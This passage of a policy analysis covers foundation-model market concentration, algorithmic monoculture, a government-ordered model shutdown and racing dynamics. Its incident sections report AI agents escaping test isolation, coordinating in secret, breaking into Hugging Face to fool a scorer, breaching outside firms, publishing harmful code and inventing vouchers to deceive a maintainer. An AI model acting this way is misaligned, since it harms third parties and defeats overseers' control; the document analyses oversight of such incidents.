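| Count all sales that depend on OpenAI's models together | 69² | 4,761 |

Google adds 49 points. The remaining 24% of the market would add at most 576 points, if one company held all of it. The total is between 2,470 and 3,046 points if the two sellers are counted separately, and between 4,810 and 5,386 if they are counted as one underlying developer. The market was highly concentrated by either method, but the lower range is about what three or four equal companies would produce, and the higher range is about what two would produce.

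The right way to measure concentration depends on the question. Counting sellers makes sense for a business choosing an office assistant, because it could play Microsoft and OpenAI off against each other on price and service. But if OpenAI's model had a hidden bias, a customer who switched between them might not escape it, since both assistants may use that model. A safety regulator would do better to count underlying models.

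A market can also look less concentrated when concentration is measured by model instead of by developer. If a developer has 60% of a market, split equally among three models, it adds 3,600 points to an index of developers but only 1,200 to an index of models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) calculates the index both ways from 2025 data on OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers use hundreds of models through one connection. In that data, a few commercial developers dominated some types of work, including programming, translation, and legal and health tasks. An average for the whole market can therefore make it seem that a hospital or law firm has more suppliers to choose from than it does.

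### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Concentration has fallen since 2023. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the HHI for services that run language models for customers dropped from 4,558 points in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% in 18 months. The paper calls the market "moderately concentrated", which fits an older American threshold of 2,500 points, but the market is still highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines. The four largest companies had 81% of it. The paper's early 2024 estimate of 3,215 points falls outside both ranges calculated from Korinek and Vipra's shares, so the direction of these estimates is more reliable than their level.

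The market leader has also changed often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. The ten most popular models that December had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, its customers are mostly young software companies, and about half of the use is programming. A hospital that has to retest its X-ray tool, or a bank that needs internal approval, would probably switch more slowly. The study also leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, who may be more influenced by habit and by the assistant that comes with their phone.

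The best models remain close in ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index. These were the top scores on it for five leading developers as of May 2026, with the original GPT-4 for comparison.

| Developer | Model | Score | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 | No |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 | No |
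| Meta | Muse Spark | 155 | No |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 152 | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 | No |

The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the four closed models is uncertain. The table covers only models that developers have released or tested publicly, so it would not show a large lead that one company had kept private.

Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January; its earlier estimate was three months. An October post listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the delay for cyber skills at six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute. These figures cover different skills, so they do not show that the delay is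 growing. A delay of a few months matters more when models improve quickly. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that closed models are more robust and more useful than open ones with similar test scores. Customers seem to agree. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same test results, yet never accounted for much more than 30% of usage on OpenRouter. Cloutier and colleagues think the summer of 2026 may be a turning point, because the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

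Demirer and colleagues calculate that the price of using a model as capable as the best of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold, a huge gain for customers whose needs have not changed. Lower prices do not by themselves prove that competition is strong, because a monopolist would also pass on some of a large fall in its costs. Closed developers rarely change a model's price after launch, and they often sell a new version at the old one's price. The average price customers paid per token stayed about the same in 2025 because many of them moved to better models. Closed developers therefore seem to compete more on quality than on price, while the companies that run open-weight models compete on price.

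The HHI also doesn't account for investments between competitors, such as Google's stake in Anthropic. If a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google loses a sale but recovers a little of it through that stake, so it has slightly less reason to fight for that customer. Korinek and Vipra's October 2024 list also includes Nvidia as an investor in both OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which uses Amazon's chips for training. In its 2024 funding round, OpenAI asked investors not to back its competitors. Such a promise prevents one investor from owning parts of several rivals, but it also makes it harder for OpenAI's competitors to raise money.

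These ties have not stopped developers from using several distributors. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, though all three clouds depend on Anthropic for it.

### What market power would cost

If the market did tip, customers would pay more, and so might people who never use AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from one foreign supplier. The supplier charges each company a subscription-like access fee and a usage fee for every unit of work. Companies in one part of the economy decide whether to adopt AI, and those that do stop employing less skilled workers, who have to find jobs in the rest of the economy.

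Athey and Scott Morton compare the country's real income with AI (W₁) to its real income without it (W₀):

W₁/W₀ = (c₀/c₁)^α × (F/(F+φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)

- c₀ and c₁ are the cost of making one unit of a product without AI and with it, including the usage fee.
- α is the share of their spending that households devote to the sector that can use AI.
- F is the fixed cost that each company in that sector already pays, and φ is the access fee.
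- σ measures how easily customers switch from one company's product to another's.
- Y₀ and Y₁ are national income without AI and with it.

Suppose α is 0.4, σ is 3, and AI reduces the cost of a product by 30%. With no access fee, the formula's cost term is about 1.15, a gain of 15% before any change in national income. If the supplier then adds an access fee slightly larger than each company's existing fixed cost, only about half as many companies can survive. Customers have less variety, and the access-fee term falls to about 0.87. Multiplying the two terms gives 1.00, so the gain disappears. If wages do not change, this is also the highest access fee the supplier can charge, because companies would do better without AI at any higher fee.

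The country can end up worse off than before, because the fees go abroad and national income may fall. Displaced workers can earn less when AI replaces them, and their wages can buy less when the supplier raises its fees. In simpler models, a higher price for labour-saving technology brings back some jobs. In this model, a company either uses AI or does not, so a moderate fee increase makes products more expensive without bringing back any jobs.

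Athey and Scott Morton also find that capping only one of the fees may not help, because the supplier can raise the other. For example, a regulator that capped the price per token would also have to watch subscription charges.

The model shows how these losses could happen, not how large they would be. It fits the United States, which keeps much of the profit from AI, less well than a small country that buys all its AI abroad. Athey and Scott Morton think it may still be a useful approximation where domestic profits reach few people. The model also assumes a single supplier, which no country has today. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that open-weight models and companies that catch up quickly may limit what the leaders can charge.

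### How to tell whether the market is tipping

Several observations would help to distinguish a market that is tipping from one that only has a temporary leader.

| What to watch | Evidence of tipping | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The best models | One company stays well ahead for several generations | Several companies stay close and take turns in the lead |
| Open-weight models | The delay grows to a year or more, or their developers stop publishing them | The delay stays at a few months |
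| Costs | Training costs grow faster than revenue, and developers drop out | Revenue keeps up, and new developers can still raise money |
| Customers | Businesses stay with a supplier that has become worse and more expensive | Businesses move within weeks or months |
| Unreleased models | The leader's internal models speed up its research, and outsiders cannot buy anything similar | Competitors soon release models that are just as good |
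| Prices | Prices rise after a competitor leaves, and stay high | Higher prices attract a new competitor |

No single observation is enough to show whether the market is concentrated and will stay so. One company could lead for two years because it had a good idea that others then copied. Prices could rise because chips became scarce, which would affect every developer.

Interconnects predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese developers of open-weight models could have trouble raising money as early as the end of the year, and that their models would start to fall behind three to nine months later. If closed developers then raised their prices and nobody replaced the Chinese models, the case for price control would become much stronger. If a chipmaker or cloud company funded new open models to sell more computing power, customers would still have an alternative to closed models, but it would depend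 on that company's continued funding.

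## Do the harms start where sector regulators cannot reach?

Even in a market with several good suppliers, foundation models could cause three kinds of harm that a regulator of medicine, banking or education might not see or be able to correct. Many firms could repeat one model's mistake, a model could become unavailable to all its customers at once, and a model could harm people who never bought or used it.

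### When three banks make the same mistake

Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 10% of the applicants who would have repaid a loan. If the banks' mistakes are independent, all three reject 10 out of every 10,000 such applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%). If all three follow the same model, they reject the same 1,000, who cannot borrow from any of them. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

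Computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with fields of a single crop that one disease can destroy.

The example assumes that the model is no more accurate than the banks' own staff. A more accurate model would make the choice harder. If it wrongly rejected only 4% of sound applicants, each bank would turn away 400 of them instead of 1,000, but every bank would reject the same 400. The banks would lose fewer good customers, while forty times as many people would be unable to borrow from any of them. The example also makes human judgement look better than it is, because loan officers at different banks often share the same prejudices, so their mistakes are not fully independent.

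Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can also hurt the firms that use it. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the second name on the list. With its own evaluators, it would get an independent ranking of the remaining candidates.

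These invented figures show how that can go wrong. Each is the average quality of a firm's hire on a scale of 100.

| | Competitor uses its own evaluators | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 77 | 75.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 79 | 76 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does. Both therefore adopt it and end up with 76, although they would have had 77 if neither had adopted it.

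The proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm ahead of it judges less accurately. Under these conditions, some algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators will produce the trap, however good those evaluators are. An almost perfect algorithm would not, because both firms would hire the best people available.

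The welfare loss from monoculture may be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. This conclusion concerns total welfare, so a few applicants could still lose every opportunity.

### Do shared parts make models fail the same people?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems built from the same parts fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the failures were independent. In the bank example, the result is 10% divided by 0.1%, or 100. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than chance would predict.

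The first experiments used 1,000 German loan contracts and a large set of US census records to train models for different predictions, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Models with the same training records generally failed the same individuals more often, although their error rates were nearly identical. The overlap was much weaker for racial groups, where the ratio of observed to expected shared failures was close to 1. A supervisor who only compared approval rates by race could miss the overlap among individuals.

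The experiments with foundation models gave mixed results. In one, the researchers trained models to find earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected models adapted from a shared image model to overlap more in their errors than models trained from scratch, but the models trained from scratch overlapped most. With a language model, the overlap was greatest when the researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. Fine-tuning the whole model reduced the overlap. How a customer adapts a model can therefore affect how much of the supplier's error the customer inherits.

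These models are old and small by current standards, but the experiments come closest to the case that would most trouble sector regulators, in which one model serves a bank, an employer and a school and fails the same person at all three. The evidence for that case is weaker than for overlap within one industry.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

More competition may not reduce shared errors much, because even different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. In a separate collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

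Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Customers who all buy the best models may therefore get less variety than one would expect from the number of suppliers.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs. They simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% figure may overstate how many the firms wrongly excluded.

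The same simulations also showed a benefit of monoculture. When firms had to fill a fixed number of jobs, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. This argument for monoculture applies less well to loans, because a bank doesn't have a fixed number of places to fill and can usually lend to every sound applicant.

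More recent tests support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A law firm that checked one model's answer against several others could still be confident in a wrong answer.

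Some of this agreement comes from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that raw agreement depends on how tempting a wrong option is, and a tempting option may fool people too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude shared some confident errors on hard science questions. But this result was based on only 12 shared wrong answers and was not statistically significant.

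None of these experiments observed decisions by real lenders or employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that someone will be excluded everywhere. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof, so he takes the other dangers of monoculture seriously.

### Who could correct a shared mistake?

In the bank example, the banks' supervisor has the best chance of catching the problem. It has authority over all three lenders and could compare the people they refuse, instead of checking each lender's average. It could then require staff to review the model's rejections. If staff at each bank independently approved half of the sound applicants whom the model rejected, the share rejected by all three banks would fall from 10% to 1.25%. The share would fall less if staff usually deferred to the model.

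The supervisor could not see whether the same people were also losing job offers or university places. A consumer authority could in principle request records from all three fields. A competition authority could encourage more suppliers to enter the market, but the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest this would only partly help.

An overseer of developers could look for errors that models share before a model reached customers, and could ask developers to correct the worst of them. Much of this would not need new legal powers. Kim and colleagues worked largely from test answers that were already public, and they encourage the organisations that run model leaderboards to track shared errors continuously. The case for a new regulator is therefore weak here, except where developers will not fix a fault that only they can fix.

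### The Fable 5 shutdown

Government action can quickly cut customers off from a model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched only days before. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the ban included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate customers by nationality, so on 12 June it shut off both models for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

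The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. Customers therefore could not judge how long the shutdown might last.

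The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said in a notice, reproduced by Willison (2026), that it would begin restoring access on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back only for a limited group of approved American organisations, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026).

All customers lost access to the two models, but Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Because Fable 5 was so new, few companies are likely to have rebuilt an important product around it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene, rather than measured losses. The shutdown was therefore a milder test than withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would be.

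### Everyone's backup plan at once

Sector regulators can make firms prepare for an interruption, as financial supervisors do when they require banks to have tested plans for leaving important suppliers. These plans probably work well when one bank leaves a supplier, but they may fail if all of the supplier's customers leave at once, and a regulator that sees only one sector cannot tell whether they would.

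Suppose one developer answers 40% of all requests to AI models and stops for a week. Its competitors answer the other 60%, so they would need 67% more capacity to replace it. Banks might account for only five of the 40 percentage points. A financial supervisor who asked only whether the banks could switch would find that competitors needed about 8% more capacity, and might consider that manageable without counting the hospitals and schools that would need the same spare chips.

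A cross-sector authority or an overseer of developers could add up the demand by asking developers who their customers are. It could then require the largest developers to keep an older model running during an emergency, or rank uses by priority. Competition law would be less useful, since a developer that suffers a fault or obeys a government order has not abused its position.

An overseer could also cause the interruption, as the Commerce Department did in June with an order that Anthropic could obey quickly only by cutting off everyone. An agency that understood how the company identified its customers might have foreseen this and written a narrower order. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure would normally at least give a developer the chance to fix a problem first.

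### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing open models, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype never intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026). The prototype had no customers, so no medical, financial or education regulator had any reason to know it existed.

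The agents used a software server inside OpenAI first to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and later to attack other systems. OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds when Hugging Face stopped the intruders.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
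| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the server, and an alert followed | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The server failed | Staff found the break-in, took the server offline and blocked the routes they knew of |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents found another way out | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut them off on 13 July | OpenAI did not know |
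| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and went public |

OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as the test intended. They already knew how to produce the correct answers, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned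 tasks.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI on this review. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Because there were so many records, the researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

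The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation, so the evidence about missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. The company admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's investigation also found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour.

### Could an overseer have acted sooner?

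An overseer of developers had the best opportunity to intervene between 5 July, when OpenAI found the break-in on its own server, and 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule had been in force and covered that discovery, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July. OpenAI had already resumed testing by then, but an official could still have asked it to stop.

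A report to an official might not have been enough. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents, so they could not have explained it. An inspector who could read the records, or a rule requiring an outside check before the tests resumed, would have been more likely to work. But the rule would also delay tests that developers use to find dangerous abilities before release.

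Cross-sector authorities got involved later. The FTC could investigate the companies only after the incidents, and the European Commission could not enforce its rules on model providers until August. Lawyers still dispute whether those rules cover models in testing.

Anthropic's incidents are a harder case for reporting rules because the company did not know about them. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of a total of three outside organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake by the company and a contractor had left them connected to the internet.

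In one case a fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran. The third model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. An overseer that required regular searches of test records might have discovered the January incident months earlier, but a duty to report known incidents would not have helped because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

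Voluntary disclosure has gaps too. OpenAI did not reveal that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. In August, Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reasonably objected that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. METR has since documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

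### Defences at the other end

The organisations under attack sometimes stopped the agents before the developers did. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents six days before an alert led OpenAI to them. The public registry where Anthropic's model published a harmful package removed it automatically after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations in its first disclosure, and neither had detected the intrusions, although the models had used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Ordinary security rules could have prevented much of this harm. A financial or health regulator can impose them on a bank or hospital, but a small software company may have no regulator that checks its security.

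In another incident, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 in July when the model tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project. The last defence was the project's maintainer, who refused the code, then refused it again after the model invented people to vouch for it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs.

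Anthropic later replayed the test to see whether a warning would have helped. When researchers edited the model's notes to say that real people could be harmed, the chance of it starting the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real. Controls before a test begins may therefore matter more than warnings during it.

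The institute, a public body, had given the model internet access and switched off Anthropic's safety filters to measure its full abilities. A government overseer that tests dangerous models would need to contain them at least as carefully as it expects developers to.

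## Does competition between developers make AI safer or less safe?

Policies that bring more suppliers into the market could put the public at greater risk if competition makes developers careless. But competition authorities already do part of a safety regulator's work by promoting competition if it makes developers more careful.

### How rivalry and monopoly affect safety

When extra testing delays a model's sales, a monopolist loses little because its customers have nowhere else to go, but a developer with close rivals may lose customers for good. Vipra and Korinek expect this pressure to make developers spend less on safety research and rush to release models with dangerous abilities. One developer's choices can also weaken another's safeguards. After Meta published the parameters of its Llama model, researchers used them to design attacks that got past the safety restrictions in ChatGPT,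 Claude and Google's chatbot.

A small number of developers is also easier to watch. A regulator with 100 experts could assign 25 to each of four companies, but only five to each of 20.

Vipra and Korinek think market concentration might speed up the development of dangerous models, because a monopolist would have more to invest and could use its buying power to secure scarce chips and engineers. If customers paid developers $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, six equal developers could each put at most $10 billion into their next model, while a single developer could put in all $60 billion. But a monopolist has less reason to hurry, since a new model would mostly replace sales of its old one. The worst case may be a leader with monopoly profits that still fears a challenger, because it has both the money and the motive to rush.

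A company without rivals also has less reason to improve quality. A hospital that catches a model inventing drug doses can switch to a better model if one exists. Anthropic has tried to make safety a selling point, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top", but buyers can reward safety only when they can recognise it.

A rich monopolist can also lobby harder, and a regulator it has captured will not enforce safety rules against it. Because both competition and monopoly carry dangers, Vipra and Korinek propose combining an open market with safety standards.

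### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument about haste into mathematical form. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

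A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

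*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The following results use the model's formulas with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, so ability can matter up to twice as much as skipping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
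| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, while reducing the enmity between them makes it safer. With five teams, none of which knows any team's capability, including its own, halving the enmity (*e*) reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

Knowing each other's capabilities makes things worse because teams can see when the race is close. If *e* = 1 and everyone can see that the leader is 0.3 points ahead, the leader will choose a safety level of only 0.3. At any higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

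Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

Real developers can see each other's released models and test scores, so the bottom row of the table probably describes them best. This is not a reason to avoid inspecting their precautions, because the harmful information in the theoretical model is about capability rather than precautions.

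The model assumes one race with one winner, whereas companies release new AI models every few months and can learn from a small accident before a large one. It has no customers, courts or regulators, and precautions never make a product easier to sell. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every team the same enmity and ignored uncertainty about how safe each project is. A team's capability also does not depend on the number of rivals, so the model cannot be used to test the worry that monopoly profits would speed up development.

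Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but competition authorities scrutinise mergers. They also suggest agreements between teams to take more care than each would alone. A legal minimum level of safety could have the same effect. In their model, if every team had to keep its safety level at 0.9 or higher, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%, however many teams took part. Competition and safety oversight would then conflict much less, provided that a regulator could measure safety, which nobody can yet do that precisely.

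### What developers have done

Developers publish safety frameworks that describe which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some of these promises depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since 2024.

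Clauses that let a developer weaken its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker have a reasonable justification, since strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if criminals can get the same help from another. But if two companies had such clauses, each could treat the other's weaker safeguards as permission to weaken its own. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer would limit this.

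In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to hold back any model for which it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping alone while others continued would not make the world safer. These changes are evidence that competition affects what companies are willing to promise, but a weaker promise does not prove that a company has weakened its safeguards.

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not private companies acting alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist. It described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support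 international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

That month, OpenAI unilaterally paused a type of training and work on its next model, Astra, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. So a company can pause alone despite competition, but this pause followed a public embarrassment. It is less clear whether a company would pause over a danger that only its own staff knew about.

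*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their dangers. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and because the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of agents could do. He feared that such a group could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

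Amodei proposes three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. Training would continue, but developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would check this.

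The leaders of three rival companies agreed the same day. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" and reshared his own proposal that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his plan for a standards body (Sharma 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). President Trump dismissed the calls, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

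Both companies trapped in a race and companies that wanted to compete less at their customers' expense would want a joint slowdown, so the September statements are weak evidence of the companies' motives. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators before its competitors had agreed to is stronger evidence, because it burdens Anthropic without restraining any other company.

Commitments since then have mostly concerned safety checks. The six companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord in September agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not limit the pace of development. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that those three companies also plan a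 standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. But courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by explaining their purpose. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could see a joint pause by AI labs as an agreement to limit output.

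A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, holding that an industry cannot defend itself by arguing that competition itself is the problem. A court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is much greater and falls on people outside the market, but a company that lost the case could owe its customers three times their losses.

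When companies agree to pause AI development, the legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme in which a developer stops work when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failure would still stop another's work.
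- If the companies promise one another to stop, the risk is greatest.

For the pause to work, the companies would want verification and penalties for cheating, but these would also help prove in court that they had made an agreement.

Sharing safety tests usually carries less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Google would be doing something similar if it sent its competitors a test that detects whether a model is hiding its abilities. But if the companies also told each other how capable their next models were and when they would release them, each would know how long it could delay its own release without falling behind. This could reduce the pressure to cut testing, but also the pressure to offer customers something better.

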